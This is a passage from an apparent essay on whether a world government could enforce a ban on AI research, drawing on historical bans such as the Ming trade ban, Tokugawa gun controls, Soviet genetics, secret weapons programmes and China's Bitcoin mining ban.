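Much of this rests on one comparison, between Europe and China, which differed in many ways besides the number of their governments. The most formal work on that comparison, *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), models how threats of invasion affect the size of states. China faced one severe threat, from steppe nomads, and a large state could defend against it well by pooling its soldiers. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. The model also implies that a unified China would have lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but would be more vulnerable to occasional disasters that cut its population.

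*Unified China; Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng 2014), an earlier version of the paper, tested the argument with data on how often nomads attacked and how many regimes China had at the time. This tests why China was unified, but provides little evidence of how unity affected inventors. The economic effects in the model come from taxes and population, and the model does not include censorship. Mokyr's data are more relevant. He assembled a sample of creative people to measure how much they moved, and found that mobility varied between countries and over time. But a count of people who moved can't show how much work was lost because somebody had to stay.

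Many divided regions did not industrialise, an objection Mokyr raises himself. India and the Middle East spent long periods split among many rulers, and Africa was more divided still. He answers that Europe also had a single market for ideas. Scholars shared Latin and a Church, and a good book could find readers across the continent. He quotes the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that it was not worth making Watt's steam engine for three counties but well worth making it "for all the world". Mokyr's answer is plausible, though it means that fragmentation was at most half the explanation.

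A further difficulty is that China was typically a unified empire and yet, as Ko and colleagues note, was the most economically developed region in the world for much of history. According to a review of Scheidel in the libertarian magazine Reason, Ian Morris, another Stanford historian, has argued almost the exact opposite. Unity evidently doesn't always smother invention. For an AI ban, though, a much weaker thesis than Scheidel's would still be useful, namely that a ruler without neighbours can stop a line of work when he wants to.

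Mokyr writes that technological progress may be irresistible once it is under way, but he says its persistence depends "above all" on a competitive and open market for ideas. He also observes that the world is hardly closer to unification than it was in 1600. A world government that banned AI would remove both the open market and the political division, so his claim does not show that AI would be unstoppable under such a government.

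### The Ming maritime bans

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, banned private overseas trade. Foreign goods could legally enter only with official missions that brought tribute to the emperor. A ban on commerce and shipping is an imperfect parallel to a ban on research, but it shows what happened when the government of a vast unified state outlawed something profitable.

ArcGIS StoryMaps' *The Golden Age of the Wakō* reports that the ban dated from very early in the dynasty, but that officials did not truly enforce it until 1550, nearly two centuries later, under the Jiajing emperor. By then there was far more smuggling. Silver had been discovered in Japan in the 1530s. China badly needed it, and the Japanese wanted Chinese silk, so merchants secretly traded the two on Shuangyu, an island near the port of Ningbo, where Portuguese traders also supplied weapons and goods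 from Southeast Asia. People at every level of coastal society seem to have been involved, from fishermen to the gentry. The armed gangs that lived off this trade became known as *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, although most of their members were Chinese.

The best evidence about the crackdown comes from *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014), which compares pirate attacks across coastal prefectures, using suitability for making silk as a measure of how much trade each place stood to lose. During the rigorous suppression of 1550–1567, attacks rose everywhere, but the rise was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures better suited to silk. There would be less reason to expect that pattern if the piracy had been unconnected with the ban. It isn't conclusive, because silk districts were presumably also the best places to rob. But the timing also fits a connection,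 since piracy plummeted when the court relaxed the ban in 1567, and legal private trade grew quickly in its place.

The relaxation was only partial. A new emperor's government licensed private merchants to sail from one port in Fujian province but kept direct trade with Japan illegal. Two decades of fighting had made the ban expensive, and China still needed silver. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* names the shortage of money, along with the ban itself, as a main cause of the piracy. The ban had also encouraged human trafficking along the coast. Zurndorfer, in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, links its persistence to the court's economic policies.

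Strict enforcement lasted seventeen years and turned a quiet illegal trade into a war. The data count attacks, so they don't show how much trade enforcement prevented. Trade might have shrunk a lot even as it became more violent, in which case a government that only wanted to reduce silk exports could conceivably have called the policy a success.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, are a closer match for a world government. They came to power after more than a century of civil war in which guns were widespread. About 30% of the Japanese forces in the Korean campaigns of the 1590s carried them. By the early 1640s the shoguns had expelled the Portuguese and confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* calls the result "a sort of world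 unto itself".

In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, a gunsmithing centre near Lake Biwa, the only authorised source of guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods, or sell a gun without first reporting to the government in Edo, now Tokyo. Around 1625 there were only four master gunsmith families and forty ordinary ones. The shogunate paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they would not need to look for other customers. From 1632, officials also supervised gunpowder and ammunition.

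Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this policy famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and lived almost entirely without them for over two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock", and Perrin thought it proved that people can control technology. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's reviewer was "not at all sure" that an episode in a feudal country, closed to outsiders and long at peace, could prove this (*a giant step back*, 1979).

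Historians of Japan have since rejected the central claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their archival research, which found large numbers of guns. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000. Most were old weapons from the civil wars, and farmers used them to keep boar and deer off the crops.

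Legal manufacture did collapse. Gunsmiths in Sakai, near Osaka, who had kept working despite Nagahama's supposed monopoly, made about 2,500 guns a year in the 1660s. By around 1700 they were making perhaps 500 a year, or fewer than 50 by another count. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from 67 in 1695 to about twenty in 1715. The figures for Nagahama are not much use because writers disagree about whether they are yearly orders or totals for several decades.

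Scholars disagree about whether the regulations caused this decline or people simply stopped needing guns. The historian Conrad Totman, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended". Peter Lorge agrees that peace made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth agrees with Perrin that the shogunate deliberately ended the industry. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, attributes the decline to the lack of war, the restrictions and the country's isolation together, and points out that manufacture never stopped.

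Peace alone probably does not explain the collapse of the gun market. The last great siege was in 1615, and the last serious rebellion for two centuries ended in 1638. Yet Sakai's output rose from 290 guns a year in the 1620s to several thousand in the 1650s, as villagers found lawful uses for guns in hunting and protecting crops. The steepest falls came later, at the end of two periods in which the authorities had tightened the rules, first around Edo from 1657 and then across the country under the shogun Tsunayoshi in the 1680s. It looks as though peace ended demand from armies, and regulation later removed much of the demand from farmers.

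Even that probably exaggerates what regulation achieved, because some of the farmers got their guns elsewhere. When the gunsmiths of Sakai and Nagahama looked for rural customers in the eighteenth century, they found that local smiths had already replaced them. The Sakai and Nagahama smiths needed official approval for their sales, which was slow and uncertain, and villagers had turned to "hidden guns", which people made or resold without permission. Inspectors in the 1830s found hidden guns in 498 villages around Edo. They mostly registered the guns and did not punish the owners.

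Regional lords evaded the rules too. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a page from Japan's ministry of land and transport (MLIT), the lord of Sendai covertly sent craftsmen to learn from the shogunate's own gunsmiths. He then set up a secret gun works in his domain, which kept producing until the nineteenth century. This was an underground programme run by a senior member of the ruling class. Japan's political system would have helped him, because lords commonly obeyed the shogun in public and did as they liked at home, provided there was no open disorder. In 1661 the shogunate ordered lords around Edo to license hunters' guns, and in 1675 it had to repeat the order.

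Although production slowed and partly went underground, the Japanese kept using guns. But hardly anybody improved the design. The Japanese knew from 1643 about flintlocks, which need no burning cord to fire them, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721. Flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities in Japan while armies across Europe adopted them. Japanese gunsmiths made barrels lighter and began to use screws, but the basic weapon was the same in 1850 as in 1600.

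That near-halt is the most encouraging fact here for anyone who wants to stop AI, and peace explains much of it. The shogunate did not have to restrain a population desperate for better guns. Old matchlocks were good enough for scaring off boars. Enomoto describes how villagers who could rely on the authorities for protection had less need to carry weapons, and how lords and peasants informally agreed not to shoot at each other. Villages also vetted their own members, and one refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because he seemed selfish.

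### Boats, guns and chips

The table sets AI research beside the two cases on four features that affect how easily people can evade a ban.

| | Ming overseas trade | Tokugawa firearms | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | High, and growing after the silver finds | Low for war, steady for farming and hunting | High, even without rival states |
| Producers | Merchants and crews along a whole coast | A few dozen licensed families, later also local smiths | Few makers of advanced chips, but many people able to work on algorithms |
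| Bulk of equipment | Ships and cargo | A small workshop, and guns that last for generations | Large data centres for the biggest systems, almost nothing for an idea |
| Profit from evasion | Large, and paid at the end of each voyage | Modest for smiths, but useful protection for a lord | Possibly enormous, but uncertain and perhaps years away |

AI is much more like Chinese silk than Japanese guns in its demand and profitability. People want what AI can do, and they would still want it under a world government that kept the peace. This makes Tokugawa Japan a questionable model. However, smugglers could finance each voyage with the profits from the last, while a secret AI laboratory might have to spend money for years before it had any results, all while inspectors searched for it.

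The Japanese policy was practicable because officials could identify and watch the small number of gun producers. Chipmaking is even easier to watch in this way, since advanced chips can't be made in a village workshop, as a usable matchlock could. The shogunate's stipend might also be worth copying. Paying forty-odd families to do nothing was presumably cheaper than searching Japan for guns, and a world government could likewise pay chipmakers and researchers to stay idle or do other work.

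Algorithms are different because people can copy them by learning how they work. Similarly, the lord of Sendai's agents didn't need to take the shogunate's equipment, only to learn how its gunsmiths worked. A government that reserves research for itself still employs experts from whom others might learn how to break its monopoly. The Tokugawa kept such experts at work. They went on ordering guns for their own arsenal and displayed them in processions, as rulers who exempt themselves from their own bans tend to do.

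### No outside

Neither state ruled the world, and foreigners strongly influenced the outcome in both cases. Chinese smugglers had Japanese customers and Portuguese arms dealers. Kung and Ma connect the same policy of self-sufficiency to China's later conflicts with the Western powers, which forced China to give it up. By the time Japan's shogunate began to recognize its military weakness in the mid-nineteenth century, it was nearly bankrupt and its gun industry had declined severely. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate had to let the regional lords rearm, including some it had spent two centuries trying to keep weak, and by 1868 it had fallen.

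A world government would face no such visitors. Smugglers would have no foreign buyers, and stagnation would not put the government at a military disadvantage, as Caplan argued of a state without rivals. In these respects, a determined world government could probably maintain a ban for longer than either history suggests. It would also have telephones, cameras and computers, while the shogun's inspectors had to walk from village to village.

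A world government would still have domestic rivals, as the Tokugawa did in the lord of Sendai. His gun works did not depend on any foreign power, and it apparently survived for generations under a government that feared armed domestic rivals. The comparison is also weakest where AI is hardest to control. The Ming and the Tokugawa restricted things people already knew how to do. They were not trying to prevent discoveries, whereas the Soviet Union was when it suppressed genetics.

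## Case reports of research under a ban

The Soviet ban on genetics is the closest precedent for what a world government might do to AI research, because one regime outlawed a science across a sixth of the world's land and its researchers could not easily leave. In three later cases, the organisers hid their projects: the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb, and the editing of human embryos by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui.

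### Genetics in the Soviet Union

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes exist. He taught that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings, and that breeders could therefore "retrain" a crop in two or three years. This promise appealed to the Soviet government, whose farm policies had helped cause a famine.

Between 1936 and 1938, a decade before it banned genetics, the Soviet state shot 12 of the 52 members of its agricultural academy on false charges (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died of starvation in prison in 1943. Even so, universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko, until August 1948. At a meeting of about 700 people that month, Lysenko denounced genetics in a speech that Stalin had reviewed himself, then announced that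 the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved it.

Eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics, or at least the freedom to discuss it. Three recanted on the spot and four more later. The eighth, Iosif Rapoport, refused, and it took him ten years to get back into science.

The state already owned the laboratories, so the authorities didn't have to search for them. Within three weeks, the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments. That autumn 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs, and several thousand people in all were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts.

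Most geneticists stopped their research. *The Weissmanist–Morganist Stronghold in Siberia*, a memoir by an early member of the genetics institute at Novosibirsk, describes what some of them did instead. Its title comes from the Lysenkoists' term of abuse for geneticists. One geneticist ran a state farm, Z. S. Nikoro played the piano for a living, and Nikolai Dubinin, the informal leader of the profession, found work at an institute for forestry.

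Other scientists continued their work under a different label. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a rust-resistant wheat, and at the 1948 meeting he credited it to Lysenko's school. Several leading breeders did the same. According to *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists*, scientists in the Soviet-dominated countries of Eastern Europe passed off genetics as radiation biology or microbiology, and doctors classed their genetics work as paediatrics or pathology. *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, a history of the field's Soviet beginnings, names three Soviet scientists who had taken up the genetics of bacteria or viruses by the early 1940s and carried on through the 1950s wherever they could find a place. One was Sos Alikhanian, who had defended genetics in 1948 and later ran a laboratory in an institute for antibiotics.

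The state also used some of the forbidden expertise itself. In 1947 the interior ministry took the famous geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskij out of a labour camp and sent him to a closed nuclear laboratory that it ran as a prison in the Urals. He headed its radiation biology division, which studied how radiation affects plant and animal cells. The laboratory stayed open until 1955, through the worst years of the ban.

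### How the physicists brought genetics back

Stalin died in 1953, but Lysenko won over his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1955 some 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter to the Party demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Khrushchev publicly renewed his support for Lysenko in 1957, but that same year the Academy of Sciences founded a large genetics institute in Novosibirsk under Dubinin.

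Hiroshi Ichikawa, a historian at Hiroshima University, used the Academy's minutes to study how both things could happen at once. His *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony* largely credits the arms race. Hydrogen bomb tests had made the effect of radiation on living things a military question, and studying its effect on heredity required genetics. In October 1956 five leading physicists tried to delay the election of the Academy's president because he had no plan to reform biology and had not yet given Dubinin an institute. They failed, but in March 1957 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told the Academy's leaders that "the future war would be decided by biologists". The Academy approved Dubinin's institute that June.

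Some of this work was disguised under another name. Mark Mokulsky, a physicist at Moscow's Institute of Molecular Genetics, writes in *Rebirth of the Nation's Genetics* that molecular biologists in the late 1950s could not tell government officials their real aims. The Academy named their new institute the "Institute of Radiation and Physicochemical Biology" as a cover. Other geneticists, including Alikhanian, joined a radiobiology department that opened in 1958 at the country's main institute for atomic energy. The institute belonged to the secret ministry in charge of nuclear weapons, where Lysenko's supporters had little influence.

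The institute in Novosibirsk was barely hidden. It had "genetics" in its name, although the founders put the less familiar word "cytology" first. Lysenko's supporters knew what it was, and in January 1959 they got the Central Committee to send a commission. Its members complained that the institute was ideologically one-sided and asked for places for people of their own school. Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who headed the Academy's Siberian branch, answered that he was short of space. The commission left without closing anything. The institute survived because the government needed its patron, Lavrent'ev, who could hold off inspectors even after they had seen everything.

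It was also small. The plan provided for more than 400 staff, but at the start of 1958 the institute had 101 according to archival records that Ichikawa cites, or 25 according to the memoir. The higher figure may include people who were on the payroll but still lived in other cities. After Khrushchev's first visit, the sign marking the plot for the institute's building disappeared, and a sign for a different institute went up. Construction did not begin until 1960, on another site.

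The ban on genetics lasted about sixteen years. Khrushchev was removed from power in October 1964, and genetics returned to schools and universities. Gordin, in *Lysenko unemployed*, disputes the idea of a clean rise and fall, and the old leadership certainly did not all leave in 1964. The official who had chaired the 1948 meeting was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

The field had fallen far behind by then. During the ban, scientists abroad worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology, while Soviet biologists, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, had to use methods at least half a century old. No new Soviet genetics textbook appeared between 1948 and 1963. Dubinin later gave sugar beet as an example of what farmers had missed. In 1958 his staff began breeding it with an extra set of chromosomes, a technique the official sugar beet institute still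 condemned, and by 1961 they had a strain that yielded 15% more per hectare.

Lysenko was not the only cause of the lag. *Emergence of Molecular Biology* says some of the resistance came from an old belief among microbiologists everywhere that bacteria inherit acquired traits. A few Western researchers still defended that belief in the late 1950s. But it explains slow progress in one branch of the subject, not the collapse of the whole subject.

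This case is relevant to AI mainly because the banned science needed so little equipment. Genetics nearly stopped for most of a decade, even though geneticists can do good work with fruit flies and a microscope and should have been able to continue easily in secret. Researchers also need salaries, students, journals and colleagues who will point out mistakes, and the state had taken all of these away. This is evidence that governments can suppress research even when it fits in a spare room.

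The comparison is less helpful in two other ways. Lysenko's promised harvests kept failing to appear, which gave his opponents new evidence every year, whereas a ban on AI need not rest on a false theory. Genetics also continued abroad, so Soviet biologists could follow foreign work that would not have existed under a worldwide ban. The physicist Igor Tamm, for example, held a seminar at the atomic energy institute where biologists, some of them unemployed, reported on foreign work about DNA.

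### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet government later ran the largest known programme of forbidden research. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had persuaded the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons. The state was now secretly spending huge sums on genetics, which had been illegal ten years earlier.

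Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and that the whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about twice as many. These are one defector's estimates, though other accounts are broadly similar.

The Soviet programme stayed secret even after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. The British and Americans complained in private and sent experts to four sites in January 1991, where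 their hosts denied everything. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and that year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors have never gained entry to the army's main biological laboratories.

About fifteen years passed before an insider exposed the programme. If its staff averaged 15,000, that makes one decisive informer in 225,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret laboratory with a hundred employees would operate for more than two thousand years, on average, before its first. This estimate is based on a single event and shouldn't be taken literally. Many employees did not know what their work was for, few could travel, and the state would have punished anyone who talked, whereas a world government that wanted to find hidden laboratories would presumably reward informers. Still, the case is evidence against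 the common assumption that large secrets always leak quickly.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not slow Soviet weapons research and may even have helped it, because the United States had already abandoned its own offensive programme and was not looking very hard for a Soviet one. Secrecy meant that scientists could publish little of what they found, but the programme's staff and funding grew under the ban.

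### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had also signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which, unlike the biological convention, provided for inspections. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited about twice a year to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, and the Iraqi government then began to enrich uranium in secret. Over the next ten years the project grew to employ thousands of scientists and engineers, at a cost of billions of dollars. Some of them worked at Tuwaitha, the same complex that the inspectors visited, but the inspectors did not enter their buildings and reported no violation.

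The project came to light only because Iraq lost a war. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to open any site that inspectors chose. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about bomb design. Iraq did not admit until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan, that it had run a crash programme in 1990 to make a single bomb out of reactor fuel that was under IAEA supervision.

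Iraq never produced enough material for a weapon. Estimates of how much longer it needed range from months to several years. Export controls caused part of the delay by making the most efficient equipment hard to get, so the Iraqis relied heavily on a method that the United States had dropped soon after the Second World War. This slowed the work, but it also misled Western analysts, who were not looking for such an old method. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it looked only for the methods that leading companies use.

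The IAEA changed its rules as a result. Its governing board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit places a state had not declared. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states must report far more of their nuclear activity. Inspectors may visit undeclared sites at a day's notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already at the site, and can take dust samples to look for traces of enriched uranium. The protocol applies only to states that accept it.

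In Iraq, inspectors who could go anywhere were very effective. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led survey group concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that nobody had made a concerted effort to restart it. By then the American and British governments had publicly claimed that Iraq was trying to rebuild it. Intelligence agencies had underestimated the programme in the 1980s, then wrongly concluded twenty years later that it had resumed. A government searching for secret AI laboratories would have to worry about both errors, since false alarms would send police into innocent people's homes and offices.

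The nuclear inspectors could look for the physical traces that enriching uranium leaves, an advantage AI inspectors would lack. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) treats the search for covert weapons programmes as a precedent for finding AI projects but expects AI research to be harder to detect.

### He Jiankui and the would-be cloners

Chinese health regulations from 2003 forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but set no criminal penalty. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, altered embryos anyway with a small team, hoping to make children resistant to HIV. He recruited eight couples, one of whom withdrew, and the work took about two years. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018 and a third child the following year.

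He planned to announce the births soon, and had hired a publicist, recorded videos and given the Associated Press interviews in advance. In November 2018, a few days before a summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found his entry in a public register of clinical trials and published the story first. He had already told several American scientists about the plan or the pregnancy, and none of them had made it public.

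In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon had a new laboratory, this time for gene therapy. Meanwhile, scientists and ethicists from seven countries had called for a moratorium on edited births, and researchers elsewhere who had talked of going ahead held back. Laboratory work on embryos that nobody meant to implant continued legally.

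If He Jiankui had said nothing about the gene-edited babies, he might well have escaped detection. Edited babies look like any others, and only a genetic test by someone who knew what to look for would have revealed the edits. The authorities punished him effectively once they knew about his work, but they had not discovered it themselves.

Human cloning is a contrasting case. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Dozens of countries later outlawed cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. More than one group claimed to have cloned a person. The best known was Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. It announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never supplied a genetic test. No birth of a human clone has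 been confirmed. Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, so the biology is probably not an absolute barrier.

The laws against human cloning deserve only part of the credit. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Demand is also weak, as it was for guns in Tokugawa Japan, because few people want a clone and ordinary fertility treatment already helps most couples who can't conceive.

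### Large states, small individuals

| Case | Who banned it | Who carried on | How long | How it came to light | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | The Soviet government | Scattered researchers, later institutes with powerful patrons | 16 years | Many officials knew; memoirs and archives supplied the rest | Nearly stopped, then revived far behind |
| Biopreparat | A treaty without inspectors | The Soviet state, with over 30,000 staff | About 15 years before the first key defection | Defectors | Grew |
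| Iraq's bomb | A treaty with limited inspection | The Iraqi state, with thousands of staff | About 10 years | A lost war, free inspection and defectors | Slowed, with no bomb |
| Embryo editing | Chinese regulations | He and a small team | About 2 years | His own publicity and a reporter | Others held back |
| Human cloning | Laws in dozens of countries | Nobody with a confirmed success | Unknown | Claims without proof | No confirmed birth |

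In these cases, states ran the big secret projects, while the individual worked on a small scale and wanted the world to know. Only a state can easily pay thousands of people to make something it can't sell, and only a state has a security service to keep them quiet. Scientists who act alone mostly want credit, and they can't get it for something nobody has heard of. Clonaid sought credit without producing any evidence. Scher therefore suggests monitoring public research for rule-breakers who might publish, for instance out of conviction.

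One exception to this pattern is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group that was not a state and did not want credit. It made nerve gas in its own laboratories and chemical plant, then used it to kill several people in another city in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Police had suspected the group for months but did not raid its main compound until after the subway attack.

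Doping in sport is another exception. In 2003 a coach sent American anti-doping officials a syringe containing a steroid that no existing test could detect. A chemist had made it for a California company, which supplied it to leading athletes. Nobody involved was seeking scientific recognition, and the drug was valuable because it was secret. It came to light because a competitor of its users wanted them caught.

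A hidden AI would often be more like the steroid than the edited babies, because its owner could use it to trade shares, write software or design products without ever explaining where the results came from. People who want to prove a theory about intelligence would probably still be tempted to publish, but a government would be unwise to expect people working for money or power to reveal themselves by seeking recognition.

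### What changes without a rival state

A world government would remove the worst offenders in the table and much of their motive. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had a secret weapons programme of their own, and that he kept believing it until he toured American sites in December 1991. Iraq had fought a long war with Iran and regarded Israel as an enemy. A regional governor under a world government might want a secret AI, but probably not out of fear that a foreign army would get one first.

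A world government would also remove the outsiders who helped expose these secret programs. Pasechnik could defect because Britain was a separate country that wanted his information. Iraq opened its buildings to inspectors because foreign armies had defeated it. An official who discovered the world government's own secret laboratory would have to report it to another part of the same government. These cases suggest that a world government would be better than today's treaties at catching disobedient subordinates but worse at exposing secret research by its own leaders.

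Rivalry with the West helped end the Soviet ban on genetics, because physicists won their case by pointing to American bombs and the progress of Western science. A world government would have no rivals and no foreign research to show it what it was missing, so its ban might last much longer than the Soviet ban's sixteen years. But foreign threats were only part of the physicists' case. Ichikawa points out that accidents at Soviet nuclear plants, including a major one in 1957, had created a need for radiation research at home. A world government could also find domestic reasons to allow AI research again, such as an epidemic or the need to understand an illegal system that the police had seized.

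A world government would still have rival departments, even without rival states. The Soviet ban weakened when an agency the leaders depended on protected the banned scientists and gave their work an acceptable name. A world government would have many such agencies. A ministry of health or energy might shelter AI research by calling it statistics or automation, and an inspector who noticed would have to challenge a minister to stop it.

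### The projects nobody found

A list of secret projects can only include those that somebody discovered or confessed to. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear bombs and later dismantled them. No treaty had forbidden it to build them at the time. Foreign governments had long suspected the programme, but they learned the details because President F. W. de Klerk chose to reveal them, and without his disclosure it might still be only a rumour.

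Leaving out programmes that were never discovered can make exposure look more likely than it is. Biopreparat and Iraq's project together ran for about 25 years before their two exposures, which gives an exposure rate of 8% a year. At that rate, a fifteen-year project has a 29% chance of finishing unnoticed. If two similar programmes each ran for fifteen years and never came to light, the rate drops to 3.6% and the chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 57%. Nobody knows whether the true number of undiscovered programmes is zero or twenty.

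Relying on known cases also distorts the pattern. People who break the rules may tend to seek attention, or there may be many who don't, and He Jiankui is famous because he did. Another doctor could have edited an embryo, delivered a healthy child and told no one, leaving no record.

Evidence that emerges after a ban ends is less vulnerable to this problem, because people who broke the ban can usually talk without fear and may even be proud of what they did. Soviet geneticists have had that freedom since the late 1980s. Their memoirs, and the archives that opened afterwards, describe disguised wheat breeding, a few surviving groups, a prison laboratory and some well-connected patrons. They don't describe a large hidden school of genetics that kept pace with the West, though its members would have had good reason to talk about it if it had existed.

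Success can also be hard to hide. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a superintelligent machine might reveal its existence whether or not its owners wanted it to. The absence of such an event is evidence that no secret project has succeeded, but it is very weak evidence of how many people have tried.

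## Observed black markets in computing

Illegal computing is easier to measure than illegal science, because nobody can count the secret laboratories that escaped discovery. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, an industry it had dominated. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have estimated that a great deal of computing went on despite each policy.

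### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess numbers, and the first to find a valid one adds the next batch of payments to the currency's public record and earns new bitcoins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

*Bitcoin mining* (2022) and earlier releases from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance give the best-known figures on where miners work. They put China's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate at about 75% in September 2019, 67% in September 2020 and 46% in April 2021. The Chinese government ordered the mines to close in June 2021, and the centre recorded no mining in China in July or August. China's share then jumped to 22.3% in September and was still 21.1% in January 2022, second only to that of the United States.

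Both the zero and the jump are suspicious. A lone miner almost never wins, so most join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and splits the reward. The centre gets its data from a few large pools that report roughly where their members connect from, so a miner who hides his location from the pool shows up in the wrong country. The centre's map put 3% of the world's hashrate in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. It also doubted that anyone could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s within a month. It thinks many Chinese miners never stopped, but disguised their location while the crackdown was fresh and took less trouble over it later.

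But the crackdown did shut down many machines. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from Bitcoin's public record without knowing where the miners are. It hit a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, and took until December to return to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. One day's estimate is noisy, but miners lying about their location couldn't have caused such a large fall.

The centre's figures also give a rough estimate of how much mining survived. In early 2021 China had 46% of a world total of about 150 EH/s, or roughly 70 EH/s. By January 2022 it had about 40 EH/s. If the location data were right by then, somewhat more than half of China's mining had survived or restarted within seven months of the ban, even though its government is among the most watchful in the world.

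Much of the rest went abroad. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that by August 2021 the United States had the largest share of mining, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. Kazakhstan's share reached 18% before power cuts, a week without internet and a stricter government pushed it down. By February 2022 the world's hashrate had set a new record. So the ban slowed mining within China and reduced the world total for about half a year, but a good deal of the mining moved to places such as Texas and Kazakhstan, where a world government could have closed the mines too.

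### The share since then

In November 2025, Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds* (2025) reported that China had climbed back from zero to third place in Bitcoin mining, with 14% of the world's hashrate at the end of October. That figure comes from the *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) by Hashrate Index, a service run by the mining company Luxor. The data company CryptoQuant put China's share at 15% to 20%. Hashrate Index's update for the third quarter of 2026 puts it at 12.2%.

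| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Hashrate in China (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | | Cambridge |
| September 2020 | 67% | | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

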